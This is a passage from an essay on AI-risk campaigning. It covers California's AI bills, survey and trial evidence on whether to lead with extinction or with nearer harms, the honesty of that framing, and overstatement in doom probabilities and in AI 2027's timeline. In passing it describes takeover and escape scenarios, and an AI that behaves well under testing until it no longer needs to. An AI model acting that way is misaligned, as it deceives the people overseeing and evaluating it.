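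SB 53 did not use up California's willingness to regulate AI. Less than a year after it took effect, legislators were proposing measures that went far beyond SB 1047, though none has passed. But SB 53 probably did not cause this. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been well outside the Overton window a year earlier, and he attributes the change to events. The hack would have alarmed legislators even if California had no reporting law.

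Mowshowitz supports SB 27, but says he would not have supported such a bill a year before, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Wiener has moved in the same direction. In February 2026 he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. In November, hours after winning a seat in Congress, he said "We need to slow this down" and backed a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Both men are at least as likely to have changed their minds after a year of alarming news as to have wanted stronger laws all along, but an opponent could take the changes as proof that people who ask for a small law always mean to come back for a large one. Campaigners who did want a halt all along cannot say they changed their minds, and will be in a much better position if they disclosed that aim when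 they asked for the small law.

A weak federal law can also override stronger state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would set federal rules and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. As drafted, it could block some of the testing and control requirements California is now considering. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill would also override some state laws. Wiener wants a strong federal regulator but opposes broad limits on what states may do. A campaigner offered a modest federal law that overrides state laws would have to compare it with SB 27 as well as with having no federal law.

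## Leading with nearer harms instead of extinction

A campaigner can ask for exactly the law she wants but give people a reason other than her own. Suppose she wants the government to test every powerful AI system before release because she fears that one will escape human control. She could tell a meeting of parents that the tests would catch chatbots that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. That may well be true, and the parents will probably care more about that harm than about the one she fears.

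### The proposal

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend something like this to everyone who campaigns on AI risk. They argue that lobbyists and officials mostly decide issues that voters do not consider important, and that voters do not yet consider AI important. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, although scientists had been warning of extinction for more than two years.

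Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships. They hope that pressure over these harms will create what they call "policy demand". A legislature that responds to a teenager's suicide might require safety tests before release and outside audits, make developers legally liable, and protect whistleblowers. These measures could also make a catastrophe less likely. They call this kind of mobilisation necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, since ControlAI recruited 125 lawmakers using the word "extinction" and very little public pressure, though it has not yet won a law.

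Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for not starting with extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling, so they don't expect AI to become dangerous as fast as it might. They also engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers take all three reasons from work on other subjects, and admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

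### Two rankings of harms

They do have evidence about which messages people prefer. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

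This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other but cannot show that any of them works. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score badly for others to score well. Even if all 18 had persuaded everyone to write to Congress, one would still have ranked last.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the whole theme's result. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and as worst about equally often. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have had the same effect on the existential risk theme. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth out of six themes, although according to the paper's abstract it was the worst in all demographic groups.

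Focus group participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the risk of losing them with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This is a problem for anyone hoping to mobilise people over jobs.

The Social Change Lab's preregistered British trial of March 2026, with 3,467 participants, came closer to measuring action. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab reports that it tested 11 arguments, of which environmental damage ranked first, job losses much lower and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

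These scores are index values, not percentages of people. The top harm scores exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set the best performer to 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, the index shows how the harms compare but not how many people each one persuaded. Suppose reading about environmental damage made an extra 20 people in every 100 willing to act. A score of 14 would then mean that reading about extinction persuaded about 3. If the environmental text persuaded only 5, the extinction text persuaded fewer than 1. The difference matters to a campaigner, because in the second case no text had much effect.

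By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers all the harms together, so it doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

Extinction was a poor motivator in both rankings, but they differ on what to use in its place. Jobs ranked first in the American test and near the middle in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, and the British test did not cover children's use of AI companions. News coverage may also have affected the British result. During that test, a scandal broke over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make nude images of others, and anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers.

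*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares PauseAI's protest of 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvanian town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The difference in numbers exaggerates the petition's advantage, because signing takes much less time than marching, but the petition did achieve its aim.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act in the British trial. People who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier, so this result does not mean campaigners should try to make people angry. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* covers nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Moral outrage in the posts was associated with wider sharing of a petition, but not with more signatures.

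### Why extinction comes last

The first psychological reason, avoidance of death, fits the American results badly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed, but they got a modest response. The theme of children should have failed too, since focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming involved with chatbots. The evidence for the general theory is also weaker than it once was, because in 2022 Many Labs 4, in which several laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, failed to reproduce the result.

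An experiment with 1,200 Americans tested the effect of fear more directly. Participants read about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, while a control group read none of these versions. The fearful version raised people's estimate of the danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful version increased support for regulation in general the most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. Both the fearful and the hopeful versions made people more likely to want further information and to talk about the subject, which suggests that they weren't trying to avoid it.

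People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why the public found *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, easy to dismiss. But jobs were the public's top concern, and the same bias should have made people complacent about those too, because AI will replace most workers soon only if it keeps improving quickly.

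The lack of personal reference has the best support. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) describes evidence that people are more willing to share information and act when they see how climate change matters to them and others. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a similar effect for AI. In its experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

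However, this is as much a reason to write better about extinction as to write about something else. The most compelling story in that experiment was hypothetical and set in the future, so readers can imagine a harm that hasn't happened yet. People can also connect extinction to their own lives unaided. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's school in September when she read on her phone that AI might cause human extinction, and stopped abruptly. She saw extinction as a danger to her children. A survey that lists "children" and "existential risk" as separate themes cannot detect that connection.

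Another, simpler explanation for the low scores is that many people think extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls that found this. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* considers the danger massively overblown and says that most people they know agree. That reader is not avoiding the subject, and a campaigner who attributes such disagreement to fear of death may never answer the arguments.

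### Making the danger believable

If disbelief is the main obstacle, evidence should help, and one set of focus groups suggests that it does. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes sessions in which liberal and conservative Americans heard a script about AI and turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

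For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophe no longer seemed like an implausible scare story afterwards.

The firm gives no sample size or other numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result is relevant to ControlAI's practice of opening briefings with a list of eminent people who signed the 2023 statement. Appeals to authority may be less persuasive to conservative voters than to British parliamentarians, though a list headed by scientists should be more credible than one made up of executives with products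 to sell.

Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, reports similar tests alongside a survey of 2,911 British adults. Messages did best when they named who was responsible, described a tangible consequence and offered a clear remedy. Hopeful messages faded when they held nobody to account. A message about extinction can meet all three conditions by naming the companies, describing the hack and asking for an emergency off-switch.

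In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about superintelligence, with a video that it planned to show in cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complains that the video never defines superintelligence or explains how it would lead to extinction, and so persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another commenter replied that plenty of people have heard the argument by now. If rcc is right about the video and it fails, its failure will be little evidence of whether a clearer message on the same subject would also fail.

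### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

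This is good evidence that neither worry displaces the other in individual readers, at least in the minutes after reading. It does not fully answer the critics, who are also concerned that the two subjects compete for limited space in newspapers and limited time in parliaments. An experiment on individual readers cannot measure that competition.

The result still removes one reason for campaigners to avoid mentioning extinction. Mentioning it to people who care about biased hiring software doesn't make them care less about that bias.

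### Four different things to measure

Studies of messages about AI often appear to contradict each other because they measure different things. Concern is how worried people say they are. Policy support is whether they favour a particular rule. Salience is how important they think AI is compared with other issues. Willingness to act is whether they say they would sign a petition, donate or write to a representative, not whether they actually do.

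Support for regulation is fairly easy to raise. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) raised it with negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Support may not even need raising, since Engagious found in July that participants backed six policies, including incident reports and an off-switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

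| What the researchers measured | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Hoes and Gilardi, about 10,800 people | Headlines about extinction raised worry about catastrophe |
| Concern | Fear and hope experiment, 1,200 people | The fearful message raised perceived danger most |
| Policy support | Fear and hope experiment, 1,200 people | The hopeful message raised support for regulation most |
| Policy support | Brodeur and colleagues, 2,142 people | Negative environmental messages raised support for regulation |
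| Policy support | Engagious, focus groups | Six policies were popular with or without worry about catastrophe |
| Salience | Seismic Foundation, about 10,000 people | AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
| Which message would prompt action | Trippenbach and colleagues, 1,063 people | Existential risk came last of six themes |
| Willingness to act | Social Change Lab, 3,467 people | Extinction came last of 11 arguments |

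Hoes and Gilardi's findings do not contradict the Social Change Lab's, because a message about extinction can make people more worried and more favourable to regulation but still be less effective than a message about water supplies at getting them to sign something.

There is a similar gap between concern and action on jobs. Seven in ten Britons worry about the economic effects of job losses from AI, according to a King's College London survey that Desmarais (2026) reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*. Yet job losses were only a middling motivator in the Social Change Lab's trial. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They note, however, that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue.

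Writers cite Seismic's survey for two very different accounts of how many people worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues put the share at around 60% and say it has held steady. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Seismic did all its fieldwork in June 2025, so its survey alone cannot show a change over time. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, and a change in the question or in the countries covered could account for much of the difference. The 60% is a rough summary of several polls, including one by the British government in 2023. The share who worry therefore seems to lie anywhere between about a third and two-thirds, depending on the question, and there is no good evidence that it fell sharply.

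If the 60% figure is roughly right, about as many people in the same survey were worried about loss of control as about AI's effects on relationships (60%) or jobs (57%). In that case, a lack of concern would not explain why messages about extinction rank so low at motivating action.

Trippenbach and colleagues want AI to become an issue that politicians cannot ignore, so their proposal depends mainly on salience. Salience is the measure with the least experimental evidence. Their ranking shows which messages people find most compelling, but not whether a month of such messages would move AI up a voter's list of priorities. They rely on Google search data for that. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They admit that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

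The need they identified remains. Wiblin (2026) wrote in November, in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet see the issue as extremely important. However, their 2025 claim that extinction warnings fail to reach the public looks weaker after Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning drew a huge audience.

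### From nearer harms to catastrophic risk

Even if concern about jobs and children put AI at the top of the political agenda, the resulting laws would also have to reduce catastrophic risk for this strategy to work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites the climate movement as an encouraging precedent, because it made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. That link was easy to make because vehicles emit soot and carbon dioxide from the same exhaust pipe. But an AI system that harms a lonely teenager may have very little in common with one that escapes from its developers.

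*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* relies on a British example. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The campaign that followed contributed to the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended, including to AI chatbots. The essay acknowledges that the step from such laws to control of the most advanced AI remains unproven. The act has expanded from some harms to users to others, whereas a law against loss of control would have to cover systems that companies run internally, before they have any users.

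Some measures against nearer harms would do more than others to address extinction risk. An office that collects reports of chatbots harming children could also collect reports of models escaping from tests, and a law protecting whistleblowers would protect an engineer who reported either. But Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a campaign could instead end in shallow measures, such as age limits. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI adopted such a limit, barring under-18s from open-ended chats. This may protect children but does nothing about more capable systems elsewhere.

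The problem is most acute for data centres, because environmental harm scored highest in the British trial and many people already oppose them. In a Gallup poll that Waging Nonviolence cites, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Some local campaigns have succeeded. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and their allies in parliament defeated a huge data centre planned by Meta, and the government then restricted the largest ones to two sites.

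In Uruguay, campaigners objected that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google made the project smaller, dropped water cooling and went ahead. Changing the cooling system met most of the objection, which was a clear success for people worried about drinking water but achieved very little for anyone worried about superintelligence. A campaigner who recruits people over water should expect many of them to leave the campaign once the water is safe.

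### When leading with jobs misleads

Whether it is honest to lead with nearer harms depends partly on who is speaking. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, wants people to see AI as an issue "affecting people's material lives", according to the institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy*. Her institute is concerned with the power AI gives technology companies, so she is expressing her own concern when she talks about people's livelihoods.

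Suppose, by contrast, that a campaigner who mainly fears extinction speaks at a trade union meeting. She can honestly say that AI could take many of the members' jobs, if she believes it. But if she says, "I'm here because AI could take your jobs", she is lying about her reasons. If she talks only about jobs and doesn't give her reasons, the members will assume that she cares most about jobs.

How much that false assumption matters depends largely on what she asks the union to support. If it is a retraining fund, the members can judge it on its merits, and her private reasons make little difference. If it is a halt to AI development, they need to know why she chose it. Otherwise they will assume it is her best idea for protecting jobs, when she chose it to prevent extinction and may never have compared it with a retraining fund or stronger employment law. They might still support a halt,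 but she has withheld a fact they would want before deciding.

The reader who thought extinction risk was massively overblown shows that this is a real problem. That person would join a movement about the visible effects of AI but not one solely about extinction, partly because they think such a movement helps AI companies promote their products. If a campaign recruited them over present harms and then used their name and money to lobby for a ban on superintelligence, they would be right to feel cheated, even if every leaflet had been accurate, because the campaign would have enlisted them in a cause they reject.

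She should also check that she believes what she says about the nearer harm. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may have thought little about employment, and may repeat an alarming forecast about jobs because it tested well with audiences. She can ask herself whether she would have made the claim as strongly if the polls had favoured another subject.

Some messages about nearer harms make the risk of extinction harder to explain later. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to distinguish AI from human intelligence and to emphasise that people are involved in every step of how it works. In a pilot with 250 people, the most effective definitions described AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and made people less inclined to think of it as conscious.

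FrameWorks' research involved 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either answered questions straight away or first read a short message about AI and bias. Because every message was about bias, the experiments do not show whether bias is a better subject than extinction. FrameWorks' advice makes sense for campaigners against biased software because it encourages people to hold somebody responsible. A campaigner who fears loss of control cannot honestly adopt all of it. If she teaches an audience that AI is a pattern-finding process with people in charge at every step, she is telling them something she thinks is becoming untrue, and this will make her real worry sound absurd when they hear it from somebody else.

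None of this rules out starting with nearer harms. The script that Engagious recommends begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face break-in, then the possibility that AI itself could threaten humanity, and only then the case for regulation. Anyone who listens to the end knows what the speaker fears before deciding whether to support her. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a similar progression, in which a parent who first pays attention to AI companions gradually understands the wider problem.

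Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to connect everyday harms with "systemic" regulation, but they don't suggest that campaigners tell the people they mobilise that some of them are mainly worried about extinction. They are open about the plan in their paper, but the parents and workers it describes are unlikely to read it, and those people haven't agreed to a strategy they could discover only in a research paper.

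The campaigner therefore has to mention the larger danger before she asks for anything that depends on it. A speech can sensibly spend five minutes on jobs and then two on extinction. It is much harder to defend collecting signatures over jobs this year and mentioning extinction to the signatories next year. A poster may have room only for the nearer harm, but the sign-up page has room for a sentence such as "Many of us also think that advanced AI could kill everyone, and we campaign on that too."

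That sentence might lose her some support, but the sceptical reader objected to a movement "solely" about extinction and so might tolerate one that openly campaigned on both. Nobody seems to have measured the loss in a controlled comparison. A campaign could randomly send half its visitors to a sign-up page about jobs and the other half to the same page with the extra sentence, then compare how many sign up.

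## Certainty, doubt and overstatement

A campaigner who warns people that AI could cause human extinction can still mislead them by making extinction sound more certain than she has reason to believe it is. Sceptics accuse AI safety advocates of this, and so do some people who are worried about AI.

An accusation of overstatement can mean that a speaker claimed more than she believes or more than the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of extinction. A speaker who believes 20% and tells a rally 90% is lying. A speaker who believes 90% and says so is honest but wrong about the evidence, so her critics should attack her reasoning rather than her character. Someone who believes 90% but says 50%, for fear of sounding extreme, understates her belief and still overstates the evidence. In practice nobody can calculate what the evidence supports, so the charge of overstating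 it is very hard to settle.

A speaker can honestly hold two estimates at once. Geoffrey Hinton's have ranged from 10% to more than 50%. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Nate Soares describes Hinton saying that his personal figure is nearer 50%, but that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Soares thinks Hinton is playing down his fear. Lowering the figure could also be good reasoning, since disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to doubt one's first impression. Listeners learn most if Hinton gives both figures and explains the difference.

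### Schneider's dilemma

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to overstate in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had in effect promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. But they also wanted to prevent a disaster, which required public support and therefore media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

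Opponents have treated the remark as a confession ever since. *The Economist* began its quotation after the sentence about telling the whole truth, in a passage reproduced in *Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010). In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". In a reply published by the American Physical Society, Schneider complained that his critics almost always left out the last line of the remark. He said he had been objecting to interviews too short for caveats, and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means.

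Schneider's complaint was fair, but the full quotation is still awkward. "We have to" sounds like acceptance, and hoping to be both honest and effective does not help a scientist who has 20 seconds on television and cannot manage both. Schneider had practical answers, which his critics also left out. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing longer pieces, from editorials to books, where people who had heard the short version could find the caveats. He also urged scientists to say whether a probability was objective or subjective, and what it was based on.

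That last piece of advice applies particularly well to AI, because every published probability of extinction is a personal judgement. "There is a 30% chance that AI will kill us" sounds like a weather forecast, which rests on thousands of checked past forecasts. "I'd put it at 30%, and other researchers would say 5%" takes slightly longer to say but is much harder to misunderstand.

### How far experts disagree

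To judge whether a claim is exaggerated, readers need to know what other informed people think. The largest source is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave a median of 5%, though it worded its questions in several ways and the answers varied with the wording. Even people who worry about AI disagree widely. Astral Codex Ten (March 2023), a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, listed some of their estimates, including 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher Will MacAskill and over 90% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander guessed that the average person working on AI alignment would say about 30%.

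For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could always turn off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

About 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people presumably think the danger is real but smaller than campaigners say.

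Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the theory of AI safety, and concluded that advocates should begin by explaining basic concepts. In the survey's detailed results, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to MIRI's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek resources. (The figure is different in the paper's abstract, where only 21% had heard of the term.) Ignorance may explain the lack of worry, but it could be the other way round, since people who are not worried about AI have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample is also weak, because nine in ten of those invited did not reply and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

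Still, the surveys are good enough to rule out some claims. Field reports that in the large survey, roughly 40% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Campaigners therefore exaggerate if they say that AI experts expect extinction, as do sceptics who say that experts dismiss the risk.

### What the title of the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding of AI. They add, "We are not exaggerating for effect."

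The cover keeps the "if" but omits the important conditions about techniques and understanding. Soares told Clearer Thinking that nothing in principle prevents humanity from making an AI that does good things. Someone who sees only the title would not guess this. The title also gives no date, and Soares does not claim to know one. In the interview he said he could tell stories in which humanity has less than two years left and others in which it has 12.

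There is little reason to doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares believe what they say about AI risk. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Soares said on the podcast that he expects AI to kill him and did much of his mourning in 2012. People who exaggerate for the public do not usually tell their own colleagues the same thing for years. Alexander, who puts the risk below 25%, also thinks they are sincere. He estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95–99%, but adds that its staff are "kind of cagey" about the number.

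If that is right, "everyone dies" is slightly overstated, like saying that jumping off a cliff will kill you. Soares also uses "dies" more broadly than most readers would. In an online discussion of the book, he said he was happy to count futures in which AI turns humans into something as different from us as dogs are from wolves, or in which only digital copies of people survive. Another researcher objected that an AI that seized power might well leave some people alive in the ordinary sense, and guessed that it would kill every human about 30% of the time. If that estimate is right, the book's title is an exaggeration, though the researcher still expected a takeover to kill most people and considered it a terrible outcome.

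Soares defends the bluntness on the grounds that people often mishear him as saying that there is a tiny risk of extinction that deserves attention anyway. He dislikes even the word "risk", because a driver heading for a cliff does not discuss "gravity risk". This is a good reason for someone who believes extinction is 95% likely to avoid softer words, but it is not evidence for that estimate.

### Risk if someone builds it, and risk overall

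Many arguments about exaggeration come from confusing a conditional risk with an overall one. If *b* is the chance that someone builds superintelligence and *d* is the chance of extinction if they do, the overall chance of extinction from superintelligence is *b* × *d*. The table applies this to three invented people.

| | Chance that someone builds it (*b*) | Chance of extinction if they do (*d*) | Overall chance |
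|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Edwin | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |
| Fay | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Edwin agrees almost completely with the book's title, yet he is much less worried than Fay, who thinks it is badly wrong. His view resembles that of a real review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, which accepts that general superintelligence would kill everyone but predicts that the current projects will not produce it.

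Dora's 80% could be an average. Perhaps she gives an 80% chance that anyone who builds superintelligence will use techniques like today's, and a 95% chance of extinction if they do. If the builders use methods that they understand much better, she puts the chance of extinction at 20%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. So Dora can truthfully say 95%, 80% or 40%, depending on what she assumes. A campaigner who quotes the 95%, or a company spokesman who quotes the 40%, misleads people who don't hear the assumption behind it.

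*Stop talking about p(doom)* argues against using "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, partly because it can refer to different probabilities or different periods. Yudkowsky has suggested asking about the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant replies that developers will probably have different techniques by the time they build it, and that listeners will mistake the answer for a forecast of what will happen. The participant is right about the likely confusion, but any single number can cause it. Speakers can avoid most of it by stating the condition whenever they give a number.

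Another participant avoids numbers in writing because about half the comments will then be about the number. Two people who both say 70% may also assume they agree when they have quite different disasters in mind. But a speaker who says "everyone dies" and declines to give a probability makes it hard to check whether the words match the belief. If MIRI's leaders think the figure is 97%, saying so would not put off people who already accept the title, and it would show everyone else that they have considered that they might be wrong.

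### Whether the certainty is justified

Reviewers who accept that superintelligence is dangerous have objected mainly to the claim that disaster is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt to make a superintelligence safe, and that nobody solves a hard technical problem on the first attempt. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that their certainty depends on assuming AI will jump from harmless to overwhelming so fast that engineers learn nothing useful from studying the earlier systems. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from many smaller failures. Collier found two sentences on this jump in the book's introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on it.

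Yudkowsky might be able to show this, because AI that advances gradually can still reach a point where it suddenly becomes dangerous. Soares told the podcast that a machine clever enough to recognise a test will behave well until it no longer needs to, so good behaviour in today's systems proves very little. But that argument shows only that evidence from earlier systems may be misleading. Anyone who is 95% sure of extinction must also be nearly sure that nobody will find a way round the problem, even with years of work and help from AI systems that are not yet dangerous.

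Collier also calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems will have alien goals because developers grow them by training and do not design them by hand. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky expected people to write AI by hand, he reached the same conclusion for a different reason. A conclusion that survives a complete change in the technology may be very robust, or its supporters may have stopped testing it, and outsiders have trouble telling which. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that the book lacks the evidence to justify its title. They have an obvious interest, since they are AI developers whose critics say their work will destroy the world. Collier has no such interest and also worries about superintelligence.

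Soares compares his position to watching a six-year-old play chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. He can predict that Carlsen will win without predicting any of the moves, and he is likewise sure of the outcome with AI but unsure how it will come about. In the chess game, though, everyone knows how strong Carlsen is and which side he is playing on. Critics of the book doubt that developers will build an AI that much stronger than people, or that it would necessarily act against us.

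Yudkowsky's record is another reason not to take his certainty on trust. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Collier writes that he also predicted AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, whereas it has spent years in between. Shariatmadari adds, correctly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A failed forecast about nanotechnology cannot refute an argument about AI, but it is a reason to examine the argument more closely than if Yudkowsky had a long run of successful predictions.

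The certainty may also be unnecessary. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky thinks that if an aeroplane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, the airline should ground it first and investigate afterwards. Most people would ground it at 5%. One AI researcher who discussed the book thought a risk above 20% was highly defensible and would justify many of its recommendations, but 98% was so hard to defend that thoughtful readers would reject the message. If this researcher is right, the claim in the title is much stronger than the policy requires.

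Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody should expect them to say 20% when they believe 95%. By the standard of candour they are right, and understating their view to make the book more persuasive would have been strategic in the way that MIRI rejects. However, they could have told readers that a much lower estimate would still justify a halt. More cautious colleagues who agree about the halt can also say so in public without endorsing the book's title, and Soares has complained that too few of them do.

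### AI 2027

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about how an AI might destroy humanity, and the notes in its *Resources for Part II* say that the story "isn't a prediction". That is harder to say of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, because its title contains a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In one of its two endings, they kill humanity.

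The authors later explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it arrives by the end of that year is only 30%. The median, the year by which the chance reaches half, is 2029.

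Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was several years later. Few people who saw the title would have guessed this, since a year in a title looks like a forecast. One reader worried that if the date had been chosen to frighten people, it would exhaust the public with false alarms. One author replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he had since moved to a 50% chance by the end of 2028. So the title overstated the group's confidence, but apparently not to scare anyone.

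A critic who writes as titotal attacked the forecasting model behind the dates. Part of the model assumed that each doubling of the length of task an AI can complete would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and so on, and even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

A curve of this kind reaches any level of ability in under four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The objection is serious because the curve's shape largely determines the date and a few years of data cannot establish that shape, but the objection does not show that the date is wrong. The authors accepted some of the criticisms. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, and in the spring of 2026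 they moved their estimates to earlier dates.

Over two eventful years, the group revised its dates in both directions and published its reasons. Forecasters who never changed their dates in that time would have been ignoring the evidence, though opponents can present the revisions as proof that the first date was a scare story. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, many people will say that the prediction failed, even though the group thought this outcome more likely than not. A less striking title could have prevented most of that criticism.

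### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

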